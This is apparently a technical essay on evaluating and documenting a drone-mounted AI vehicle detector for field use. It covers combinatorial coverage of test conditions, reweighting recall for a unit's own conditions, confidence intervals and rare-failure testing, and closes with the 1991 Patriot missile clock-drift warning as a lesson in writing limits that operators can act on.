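| Sensor angle, in degrees below the horizontal | 20–45, 45–70, 70–90 |
| Weather | clear, haze, snow, rain |
| Light | day, twilight, night |
| Terrain | desert, farmland, forest, town |
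| Target density | up to five vehicles in the image, more than five |

When the crews asked whether "snow" meant falling snow or snow on the ground, the developers chose snow on the ground. They considered excluding snow in the desert, but someone pointed out that it snows in the Gobi, so they excluded no combinations of conditions. The domain doesn't include system health, which is a weakness because dirt on the lens could matter as much as haze.

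There are $3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 288$ full combinations of values. Testing each one with 50 images would take 14,400 images. That number is manageable, but the testers might wait years for some combinations, such as a crowded vehicle park in a snowy desert at night.

### Counting combinations instead of images

If all 20,000 images in a test set came from one flight in constant conditions, they would cover one of the 288 combinations, and another 20,000 from the same flight would not cover any more. Belcaid and colleagues similarly point out that several images of one drone intrusion still count as one intrusion. The size of a test set affects how precisely evaluators can measure performance in the conditions it contains, but they can't tell from its size which conditions those are.

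Combinatorial coverage does. It borrows from software testing the idea of checking small groups of values instead of every full combination. The smallest useful group is a pair, such as haze with forest. Adding up the pairs for each two factors in the example gives

$$12+9+12+6+12+16+8+12+6+8=101.$$

Of the 101 pairs of conditions, 12 combine one of 3 angles with one of 4 types of weather. Each image contains ten pairs, one for every two factors, and the 20,000 images from a single flight all contain the same ten.

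Counting only pairs is a compromise. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) notes that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software. There is less evidence for this in AI, though *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) observes that accidents involve several conditions at once and mentions a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against its background. If evaluators suspect that three factors interact, they can count triples in the same way. The invented detector has 314 triples.

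Let $U^t$ be the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values, and $D^t$ the set of those that occur in a dataset $D$. Cody, Lanus and colleagues define coverage as

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". For pairs, $t=2$. The detector's test data contain 78 of the 101 pairs, so coverage is 77%. They contain no rain at all, which accounts for 12 of the missing pairs (3 angles, 3 light levels, 4 terrains and 2 densities). The other 11 are scattered, and include snow at night.

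A unit in the field cares about its own conditions more than about the whole domain. Set difference coverage measures the share of the unit's combinations that the test data lack. If $F$ stands for the unit's conditions, then

$$SDCC^t(F,D)=\frac{|F^t\setminus D^t|}{|F^t|},$$

where $F^t\setminus D^t$ means the combinations in $F^t$ that are absent from $D^t$. Despite the name, a high value is bad.

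Suppose a unit checks a year of flight logs and weather reports and finds 60 of the 101 pairs. Of these, 15 are missing from the test data, so the set difference is 25%. Nine of the 15 pair rain with another condition the unit flies in: two of the angles, all three light levels, two kinds of terrain and both densities. The list of missing pairs is more useful to the unit than the 25%, because a commander can plan around rain. The other 45 pairs are in the test data, so 33 of the 78 tested pairs are irrelevant to this unit. A desert unit that never sees rain could calculate a much lower set difference from the same test.

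### The satellite-image experiment

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set difference coverage for machine learning and illustrated it with satellite images of aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, a set of slides by an overlapping team (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), gives the figures for this example. The researchers trained a model on about 22,000 images from Southern California to decide whether an image contained a plane. The model was 93% accurate on about 10,000 images from Northern California. After further training on northern images, it reached 98%, the accuracy they wanted.

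Their factors were all properties of the image and did not include weather or viewing angle. They took the average and variance of six colour measurements, such as redness, saturation and brightness, and divided each of these 12 factors into three bins. They then paired each bin with each possible correct answer, "plane" or "no plane", which makes $12 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$ pairs.

| Measure | Southern California | Northern California |
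| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs present, of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region's images | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The southern images therefore lacked 12% of what the model would meet in the north, while the northern images lacked only 2% of what a model would meet in the south. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that a model trained in the south performed worse in the north, but a model trained in the north showed no drop in the south. The northern dataset was less than half the size of the southern one, so someone comparing only the number of images would have expected the opposite.

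All eight pairs that the south lacked involved planes, in images that were unusually dark or had unusually varied colours, so the researchers knew which images to collect. They added 146 northern images with missing combinations, now of five values instead of two, to the training data, and accuracy rose to 96%. Adding 146 random northern images gave 95%. When they chose 157 images by a slightly different rule, accuracy was 97%, compared with 95% for random ones.

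The advantage of choosing images this way may be smaller than it looks. The researchers tested each model on the northern images they had not added to its training data, so their method also removed unfamiliar images from the test. Removing 146 difficult images from 10,000 could by itself raise accuracy by up to about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison between regions also covers only one pair. It shows that set difference coverage can indicate the correct direction when a plain count is misleading, but it gives no rule for converting a 12% difference into an expected drop in accuracy.

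An operator would also have little use for "low average redness". Evaluators preparing a handover record need factors that a crew can observe and that are known to affect the model. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a way to test whether a factor affects the model, first developed for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that applies AI to imagery. Researchers withhold one value of one factor from the training data, train a new model, and compare its performance on test images with and without that value.

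Lanus and Freeman tried this on public satellite images with 31 small detectors. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall, while season affected only recall. A random factor included as a check had no significant effect, as expected, and neither did the satellite's maximum angle away from vertical. The result for angle applies only to those images and detectors, so it doesn't justify dropping viewing angle from the invented detector's domain.

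The method requires many training runs. The invented detector has 16 single values, so it would need 16 runs, and testing every pair would take 101. The method also requires the training data and the means to retrain, which many evaluators won't have.

### How the measures can mislead

Coverage depends on which factors are listed. Suppose the crews later add camouflage, with the values "netted" and "not netted", and no vehicle in the test data had a net. The data now contain 93 of the domain's 133 pairs, so coverage falls from 77% to 70% although neither the detector nor the test has changed. If the crews never add camouflage, the record still shows 77%, with no indication that the test included no netted vehicles.

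Coverage also depends on how evaluators divide each factor into values. If they merged snow and rain into "precipitation", the domain would have 89 pairs and the same data would contain 78 of them. Coverage would rise to 88%, and the record would no longer show that the data included no rain. A supplier with a target to meet might be tempted to do this. Evaluators should divide factors according to what plausibly affects the sensor, and the crews should agree to the division before anyone calculates a percentage.

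An experiment by Cody, Lanus and colleagues shows how much a measurement of test coverage can depend on a single factor. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90 degrees. The factors they used to measure coverage were the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map that another network made by compressing the images. Without the map, they found no correlation between coverage and errors, because rotation hardly changes the other three factors.

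Even with the map, the percentage that matters to a unit in the field, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from the training images, was a poor guide to accuracy. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the network was 95% accurate, and at 75 degrees, where it was 20% accurate. So a unit can't conclude from a set difference of 7% that it is safe. The reverse share, the training pairs that were absent from the rotated images, did rise steadily as accuracy fell.

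The list of missing pairs was a better guide to the network's accuracy than the percentage. The network was consistently less accurate on images that contained a missing pair. At 30 degrees, its accuracy was 51% on those images and 76% on the rest. This supports giving operators the missing pairs as a warning. But at 45 degrees, accuracy was only 49% even on images whose pairs had all appeared in training. Coverage shows that a condition was present in the data, but evaluators still have to measure how well the system performs in it.

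One example of a pair may also be too few. One test can expose an ordinary software fault, because the fault usually appears whenever the right inputs occur together. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that AI models learn from repetition, and a single example in the training data may not influence them. In their pilot study, an uneven mix of combinations sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

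Single examples are a problem in test data too. Sixteen well-chosen images could contain all 101 pairs for the invented detector. Coverage would then be 100%, but recall measured on those 16 images would be nearly worthless. The record should therefore give the number of images for each pair, and preferably the number of separate flights.

A test set with good coverage also has an unnatural mix of conditions. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test sets became less like the training data as the researchers required coverage of pairs, then triples, then groups of four conditions. If snow makes up a quarter of the test set but 2% of a unit's year, the overall recall on that set doesn't describe the unit's recall over the year. EASA demands data that are both complete and representative, which creates the same conflict. The simplest solution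 is probably to keep two test sets, one with a realistic mix and one that fills in the rare combinations, and to report their results separately.

Synthetic images can fill gaps easily, but they weaken the claim. If the developers of the invented detector drew rain onto clear images, they could add all 12 rain pairs and raise coverage from 77% to 89%. But those images may lack the wet roads, low cloud and water on the lens that cause trouble in real rain. Belcaid and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their drones appeared in the middle of the images, so they cropped the images to place the drones elsewhere, but cropping doesn't show what a drone looks like as it enters from the side. Evaluators can calculate coverage with and without synthetic images and report both figures.

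Finally, an enemy can change the conditions on purpose. The enemy may find out which pairs the testers missed, and could then move vehicles in the rain or create a condition that nobody listed. Belcaid and colleagues give the example of a drone painted green to blend in with grass. Coverage cannot measure resistance to this, so evaluators need separate tests in which a team tries to fool the system. The list of untested pairs would also help an enemy, so it may have to be classified.

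### Deciding whether a test was adequate

Paragraph 3.3.b of the Department of Defense manual requires operational test agencies to define criteria for an adequate test, and gives two examples of suitable measures. One is how similar the test data are to the training data. The other is how the combinations of features in a dataset compare with those in the operational environment, which closely resembles set difference coverage. This is probably because the Pentagon office that issued the manual also sponsored much of the research on these measures. Most of the evidence for the measures comes from their developers and from small models.

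An agency must define criteria, but it doesn't have to use either of these measures, and the manual sets no minimum. That is reasonable. A threshold of 90% would encourage people to merge snow with rain, and it would treat all pairs as equally important when some matter far more to the mission. For the invented detector, a better criterion would be that the test data contain every pair the first unit expects to meet, with at least 200 real images from five separate flights for each, and that the record lists every exception. (The 200 and the five are illustrative. The right numbers depend on how precise the results need to be.)

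The independent test set is well suited to filling the gaps. According to the manual, it should draw on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning. Testers can use the list of missing pairs to decide which images to collect.

The crew could cover all 12 rain pairs in only four flights in the rain, one over each kind of terrain, by varying the angle, light and number of vehicles between flights. Coverage with real images would then reach at least 89%. Meeting the criterion of five flights for each pair would take 20 flights, still far fewer than it would take to test all 72 full combinations that include rain.

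The manual also says the independent set should become more comprehensive over time. If it doesn't rain on any of the test days, the testers can record rain as untested, let the unit fly in dry weather, and add rain images when they get them. The testers or units that already use the system have to supply those images, and someone has to label them before they can be used for testing. Until then, the unit has no evidence for 15 pairs, though the detector may work well in some of them.

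## Stating performance so that it can be applied to field conditions

Even a unit that flies only in conditions the testers included can't assume that the overall recall will apply to it, because its mix of weather may differ from the test's. Suppose the testers of the invented vehicle detector have 1,000 images that contain vehicles, and count an image as a success if the detector reports a vehicle in it. The detector succeeds on 752 of 800 clear images (94%), 120 of 150 hazy images (80%) and 20 of 50 images with snow on the ground (40%), so its overall recall is 89.2% (892 of 1,000).

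### Reweighting the results for a particular unit

A unit can swap the test's mix of conditions for its own. If $w_c$ is the share of the unit's vehicles that appear in condition $c$, and $R_c$ is the recall that the testers measured in that condition, then

$$R_{\text{field}}=\sum_c w_c R_c .$$

For a northern unit that expects 30% of vehicles in clear weather, 30% in haze and 40% in snow, this gives

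$$0.3\times 94\%+0.3\times 80\%+0.4\times 40\%=68.2\%.$$

The unit should expect to miss almost one vehicle in three, although the headline figure suggests about one in nine.

Software engineers call the expected mix of use an operational profile. *DeepSample* (2024), a paper on choosing test inputs for neural networks, describes the older practice of drawing test cases in the same proportions as the profile, so that the overall figure needs no adjustment. But that figure applies only to that profile, and if the model is accurate, testers spend most of their effort labelling inputs it gets right. Any unit that knows its own mix of conditions can use separate figures for each one. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests models that identify wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras, similarly treats recall for each species as more transferable than overall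 accuracy, because overall accuracy depends on which species are in the sample.

The shares in the formula are shares of vehicles, not of flying hours. A unit may fly 40% of its hours over snow and meet few vehicles there. It can't get the shares from the detector's log, because the log leaves out the vehicles that the detector missed, and the detector misses most vehicles in snow. With the true mix above, only 23% of the logged vehicles would be in snow, and a unit that used the logged shares would calculate a recall of 76% instead of 68%. To estimate the true shares, someone has to check a random sample of images, including images with no alarm.

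Hospitals have a similar problem, since they often learn a patient's outcome only if someone decided to test or treat the patient. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates how a model would perform in a new setting where the patients differ and the records are selective in this way. On intensive-care records, correcting for both problems gave more accurate estimates than correcting for either one alone. This kind of correction still needs some checked cases of every kind, so it wouldn't work on a log that contains only alarms.

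### Conditions that nobody tested

Now suppose that 20% of the unit's vehicles appear in rain, which the test left out, and that the other 80% keep the same mix as before. If the detector finds nothing in rain, overall recall is $0.8\times 68.2\%=54.6\%$. If it finds everything, recall is 74.6%. More generally, if $u$ is the untested share and $R_{\text{tested}}$ is the reweighted recall for the tested conditions,

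$$(1-u)R_{\text{tested}}\;\le\; R_{\text{field}}\;\le\;(1-u)R_{\text{tested}}+u .$$

The gap between the two limits is always $u$, here 20 percentage points, however many clear images the testers add.

An engineer might reasonably guess that the detector's recall in rain is between its recall in snow and its recall in clear weather. That would narrow the range to between 62.6% and 73.4%, but the record should label it as a guess. It would be better to run a small test. Fifty images in rain would be enough to estimate recall in rain to within about 13 points, which would shrink rain's contribution to the uncertainty in overall recall from 20 points to about 5.

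### How many images are behind each figure

The 40% for snow comes from only 50 images, and on another 50 the detector might find 16 vehicles or 25. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. For a measured share $\hat p$ from $n$ images, one good method, the Wilson interval, is

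$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

For 20 successes in 50, it runs from about 28% to 54%.

In *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Lu (2020) advises caution with the Wald interval, the simpler method found in elementary textbooks. This method adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. In Lu's example of 17 detections in 20 trials, a common correction to the Wald interval puts the upper limit at 100.5%. Lu prefers the Wilson interval or a close relative for moderate samples, and exact or Bayesian methods for samples smaller than about 20 to 40.

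The northern unit's reweighted recall of 68.2% has an interval of roughly 62% to 74%. Snow accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance, so another 150 snowy images would narrow the interval to about 3.5 points either side, while another 150 clear images would barely change it. If the unit also allows for the untested rain, its recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 79%. The headline figure's interval is much narrower, at 87% to 91%, but applies only to the test's mix of weather.

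These intervals are still too narrow if the images resemble one another. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) point out in *Pass-Fail Testing* that the usual calculation requires independent trials with a constant probability of detection. Repeated images from one flight don't meet that requirement. A standard adjustment divides the number of images by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images from each flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same flight. If the 50 snowy images came from five flights and $\rho$ is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 14 independent images, and the interval for snow widens to between 19% and 65%.

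An evaluator also has to decide which population the interval describes. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance on testing AI, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population need to be wider, because the test contains only a sample of it. Among 22 language models compared on three sets of questions, some pairs may have differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Operators nearly always need the interval for the wider population, because the images they collect in flight will differ from those in the test.

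### Failures that have to be rare

For some failures, an average is not enough. The crews might require that the detector almost never mark an ambulance as a military vehicle. Suppose the testers show it 59 ambulances and it marks none of them as military. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 trials without a failure would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%, which is a much weaker claim than "no failures".

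As Gilliam and colleagues explain, the number of trials without failure that a tester needs is

$$n=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-f)},$$

rounded up, where $C$ is the confidence level and $f$ is the highest failure rate the tester is willing to accept. (Quality engineers know this as the success run theorem, according to Quality Digest.) At 95% confidence, a limit of 1% takes 299 trials and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Gilliam and colleagues warn that very strict limits can require impossibly many trials, and that the tester then needs some other kind of verification.

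If the model makes one mistake in 59 trials, the test supports an upper limit of only about 8% on its error rate. To support a limit of 5% with one mistake allowed, the testers would need 93 trials. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because if they keep adding ambulances until the calculation comes out right, their real confidence is lower than 95%.

The figure also has to appear with its confidence level. In an example from Gilliam and colleagues, a detector gives 29 correct results in 30 trials. The seller could correctly report either 44% confidence that the probability of detection exceeds 95%, or 95% confidence that it exceeds 85%. A buyer who saw only the detection probabilities would prefer the first claim, although both describe the same test.

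### False alarms when targets are rare

Precision falls when targets are rare, as it did for the missile recogniser, and a unit can calculate the fall from its own base rate. If $\pi$ is the share of images that contain a target, $r$ is recall and $f$ is now the share of empty images that cause a false alarm, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A vehicle detector might have a recall of 90% and raise false alarms on 2% of empty images. Its precision would be 97.8% if half the images held a vehicle, as they might in a test, but 4.3% if only one in a thousand did. At the lower rate, the crew would receive 90 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones in 100,000 images.

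For half of its alarms to be correct at that base rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one empty image in 1,100. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run it on more than 3,300 independent empty images without a single false alarm. Gilliam and colleagues make a similar point about cargo inspection machines, which often need a false-alarm rate lower than their miss rate to avoid delaying trade.

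False alarms also vary with conditions. Suppose the testers ran the detector on 5,000 empty images and got false alarms on 1% of the clear ones, 4% of the hazy ones and 12% of the snowy ones, or 2% overall. With the northern unit's original mix and no rain, the false-alarm rate is 6.3% and recall is 68.2%. If one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, precision falls to 1.1%. This assumes that vehicles are equally rare in all three conditions. A buyer who read only the headline recall and a precision of 97.8% would expect much better performance.

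### The settings that belong beside the figure

A statement of performance should give the threshold first. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the detector has the recall of 90% and false-alarm rate of 2% used above, and that at 0.8 it has a recall of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises precision from about 4% to 44%, but the detector misses 12 more vehicles in every hundred. Crews would differ on whether to accept that trade. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a digital model card include a slider that shows performance at each threshold. A printed record could give the results at three or four thresholds.

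Labels such as "clear" omit much of what matters about an image. A vehicle 60 pixels long may shrink to 15 pixels when the drone climbs, and a weak radio link may force the drone to send blurred video. Evaluators can record the size of the smallest vehicle in pixels, the resolution and how heavily the video is compressed. The Department of Defense guidebook says that testers struggle to generalise from particular tests partly because these systems are sensitive to small changes in the input and because developers change them rapidly.

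Hardware can affect performance in less obvious ways. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of models that control robots, success depended heavily on the exact position of a camera on the robot's wrist. Mounting the drone's camera a few degrees off might also affect performance, though someone would have to test that. The processor used in the field can also differ from the one used in testing. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports tests of its alert software on one desktop workstation, and acknowledges that these tests do not establish how well the software works on low-power field hardware or real mobile networks.

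To fit a model onto a drone's small processor, developers often compress it, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Compression can shift the model's scores, so a threshold that suited the full model may give different error rates on the compressed one. The record should therefore identify the exact version that the testers ran. Mitchell and colleagues' card for a classifier of toxic comments shows how much performance can differ between versions with the same product name. Version 1 performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

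Finally, the record should state what people did during the test. Suppose an analyst checks every alarm, accepting 95% of the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, but when one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, precision rises from 4.3% to 30%. The new figures describe the detector and analyst together, and hold only if the analyst stays alert through 2,000 false alarms for every 90 correct ones. A short test in which half the images contain vehicles can't show whether the analyst would.

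### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that recall in each condition is the same in the field as in the test. This assumption can be wrong when conditions interact. Suppose that 120 of the 150 hazy images came from steep viewing angles, where the detector found 108 vehicles (90%), and 30 came from shallow angles, where the camera looks through more haze and the detector found 12 (40%). Recall across all the hazy images is 80%. But a unit that has to look from a shallow angle will get about 40% in haze, while a calculation based on weather alone would use the 80% figure.

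Reweighting by combinations of weather and angle fixes this, but it leaves fewer images for each combination. With 12 successes in 30 images, the interval is 25% to 58%. Some combinations have no images, and these will already appear in the count of missing pairs. The detector's test data include no snow at night, for instance, so the 40% for snow applies only to snow in daylight and twilight.

The targets in the test may also differ from those in the field, even under the same conditions. The vehicles in the snowy test images may have been trucks parked in the open, while the unit is looking for tanks under trees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of systems that recognise targets in radar images, describes how a target's radar signature changes with its configuration, materials, movable parts and camouflage, and with the radar's viewing angle. Models often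 do worse when these change. A record that reports results by weather and type of vehicle could still leave out a relevant detail, such as the position of a tank's turret.

*Mandoline* (2021) formalises reweighting. The user defines groups of inputs that might matter, and the method compares how common each group is in labelled test data and in unlabelled field data, then adjusts the test result. Its accuracy depends on how well the groups capture what has changed. Reweighting works poorly when the test and the field have little in common, and it cannot estimate performance in rain from a test that included no rain.

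Equipment faults are another difficulty because they may coincide with a change in conditions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind usually assume the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same, and aims to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together. If winter brings both snow and a frosted lens, a unit that reweights only for snow will still overestimate how well the model will perform.

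### Research on predicting field performance

A unit usually has plenty of field images but no labels for them. Several recent methods are therefore designed to estimate a model's performance from its outputs alone.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China, made over less than three days in seas that ranged from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70, which gave 560 estimates. They then used the labels to check. When they estimated error from the detector's own confidence, they were wrong by 32 percentage points on average, with equal weight for each band of true error rates. Reweighting the known errors by confidence score was no better. (That differs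 from reweighting by weather, which they did not test.)

The new method reduced the average error to 2.2 points. It compares the probabilities that the detector assigns in the new recording with the mix of labels in the training data, then counts the outputs whose distance from a matching label exceeds a threshold set using labelled validation data. With five classes instead of two, the average error was 6.2 points, compared with 38 for plain confidence.

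This is an impressive result, but the method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, which could be a serious problem for the drone crews. Suppose half the training images contained vehicles but only one field image in a thousand does. A perfect detector would correctly report almost no vehicles, and the method would estimate an error rate of about 50%. All of Zang and colleagues' recordings came from one radar at one site, so the experiment shows little about how well the method would work after such a change. They also acknowledge that the method can miss errors that leave the class proportions unchanged, such as when a detector systematically swaps two kinds of target.

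*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) covers a task closer to the drone's. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes around a possible vehicle and then discards most of them. Yoo and colleagues measured how well the discarded boxes agreed with the final ones, and how confident the detector was in them. They fitted a formula that links these measures to mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both whether the detector found the objects and how accurately it placed the boxes. They fitted it on altered copies of nine collections of vehicle images, some with artificial fog, snow, noise or blur, and then used it to predict the score on a tenth, unaltered collection.

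Across four detectors, the typical error was 4.6 points, compared with 6.9 to 9.3 for older methods. For pedestrians it was 3.6. Many of the scores were below 40, so an error of 4.6 points is not small, and fitting the formula to more heavily degraded images increased the errors. The method could help a unit notice a large drop in performance, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a recall of 68% from one of 72%, and it doesn't estimate recall directly.

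*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates recall and precision. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction for all classes can make the average look right and leave the rare class badly wrong. Li and colleagues use labelled data to correct the confidence scores separately for each class, then apply the corrections to unlabelled data. They tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks, mostly with ordinary photographs and medical images. In real-world classification, it reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. That is a relative improvement, so an operator would still need to know the remaining error in percentage points.

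All three methods need data from the field, but a unit that must decide whether to deploy at all would rather have a prediction from the test results. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) tried to make such predictions for detectors of interference with satellite navigation. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen case of interference higher than a randomly chosen normal signal. Baweja tested 13 detectors in simulation, made the interference progressively subtler, and tried to predict each detector's fall in AUC from how its scores were distributed on the original test. The prediction explained 47% of the variation in that fall among detectors not used to fit it.

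In a field campaign that switched from a stationary receiver to a moving one, the prediction explained only 11%, and it failed for types of attack it had not been fitted on. In another set of real recordings, the original AUC was up to 0.22 higher than the AUC against stronger interference. The simulation suggested that reliance on a single measurement is a useful warning sign, because detectors that relied on one lost more than twice as much AUC as those that combined all five available measurements. An evaluator could reasonably record which inputs a system depends on, but shouldn't use the prediction to fill in a missing recall.

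The order in which a test ranks systems sometimes holds under new conditions and sometimes does not. In *RoboLab*, the simulated tests ranked the robot models in exactly the same order as a separate real-world benchmark, though the scores had a correlation of only 0.68. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) compared models that judge whether a driver's eyes are open, and found that their order changed markedly on images from another source. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) concludes that nobody can predict or guarantee performance on a new dataset from a test. That seems too strong as a general rule, given the radar results, but it is the safer assumption for a unit about to fly somewhere new. A performance estimate made without labels is best used as a reason to stop and collect some labels, and it should be recorded separately from measured results.

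### The smallest table a record should contain

For the vehicle detector, the table below would be enough for a unit to do its own reweighting. Its heading should give the model version and whether it is compressed, the processor, the camera, the range of viewing angles, the smallest vehicle size in pixels, the threshold (here 0.5) and the role of any analyst (here none). The 95% intervals in brackets treat each image as independent, so readers should allow for more uncertainty where there were few flights. The last column assumes that one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, and each unit should recalculate it with its own base rate.

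| Condition | Flights | Vehicle images found | False alarms on empty images | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 24 | 752 of 800: 94% (92–95%) | 40 of 4,000: 1% (0.7–1.4%) | 8.6% |
| Haze | 8 | 120 of 150: 80% (73–86%) | 30 of 750: 4% (2.8–5.7%) | 2.0% |
| Snow on the ground, not at night | 5 | 20 of 50: 40% (28–54%) | 30 of 250: 12% (8.5–16.6%) | 0.3% |
| Rain | 0 | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

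## Writing known limits that an operator can act on

A planner can use the detector's recall in each type of weather to estimate how many vehicles it will miss, but a crew already flying over snow needs to know what to do differently. In February 1991, the US Army office responsible for the Patriot air defence missile warned users about a serious fault but left out almost everything a crew could have acted on. Four days later, 28 American soldiers died. Anyone who documents the limits of an AI system can make the same mistakes, although the Patriot's software was not AI.

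### The warning to Patriot crews

The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours at one site before moving. In the Gulf War, the Army put most batteries in permanent positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a GAO audit, explains how the system could lose track of a missile after running for a long time. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used its clock to predict where the object would be next, then looked only in that area, called the range gate. A small rounding error in the time grew with every hour since the last restart, so the range gate drifted away from the missile.

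On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received data from Israel, where commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots. (American commanders had decided against recorders, for fear that one might shut a system down.) The range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours of continuous running. Since the shift is proportional to running time, after $h$ hours it is

$$s(h)=20\%\times\frac{h}{8}.$$

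Officials at the office told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which by this formula happens after 20 hours. At the time, they did not use the Israeli data to calculate that 20-hour limit.

They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, while that version was still on its way, the office warned users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target. It promised a software change but did not specify how many hours was too long. The officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

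By 25 February, Alpha Battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and its range gate was off by nearly 700 metres. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. A restart, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. A hundred hours is just over four days, so the crew had last restarted the battery at about the time the office sent its message. If they had then restarted it every 12 hours, the shift would never have passed 30%.

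The Seattle Times' earlier *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army papers that the Associated Press obtained, reported instead that no alert went to operators and that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO's auditors worked later, interviewed the officials and checked the code, so their account is probably better. In both accounts, the crew had no figure for how long the system could safely run.

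A better warning might not have saved the barracks, though a restart would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire. Army investigators thought the clock error was the most likely cause but said nobody would ever know for sure. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, mentioned serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The five parts of a usable limit

The project office could have written a much better warning with what it had.

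| Part | Message of 21 February | What the office could have written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Very long run times | Continuous running since the last restart |
| Number | None | A 20% shift after 8 hours and, by calculation, 50% after 20 hours |
| Effect | The target is offset | The radar loses the Scud and the battery cannot engage it |
| Sign | None | The number of hours since the last restart |
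| Action | Await new software | Restart every 4 hours |

As a message to crews, this might read:

> Restart the weapons control computer every 4 hours until you have installed the new software. The range gate drifts while the computer runs. Israeli crews measured a 20% shift after 8 hours, and we calculate that the shift will reach 50% after 20 hours. At 50%, the radar will lose an incoming Scud and you will not be able to engage it. Log every restart and schedule the next by the hours elapsed, without waiting for a tracking problem. A restart takes up to 90 seconds, so agree the time with neighbouring batteries.

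Restarting every 4 hours would keep the shift to about 10% and take the battery out of action for at most nine minutes a day. GAO doesn't say when officials learned of the 50% limit, so the office may not have known about it in February. The office could still have sent the 20% figure and the advice to restart.

A crew needs all five parts. If the number is missing, readers supply their own. "Very long" meant more than a few hours to officials in Alabama, but might have meant weeks to a crew at a permanent site. If the effect is missing, a drifting range gate sounds like a maintenance problem. If the action is missing, a crew that knows the danger can only wait for a software update, which takes one to two hours to install.

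The warning sign is the hardest part to write. Maj. Larry Hollars, who commanded Alpha's battalion, was watching a monitor and grew worried when the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base and Alpha's radar wasn't tracking it. A Scud covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds at the speed GAO gives, and a restart takes at least 60 seconds. The failure to track was a real sign of the fault, but it came too late for a restart. Crews need a sign that appears while they still have time to act, which here was the number of hours since the last restart.

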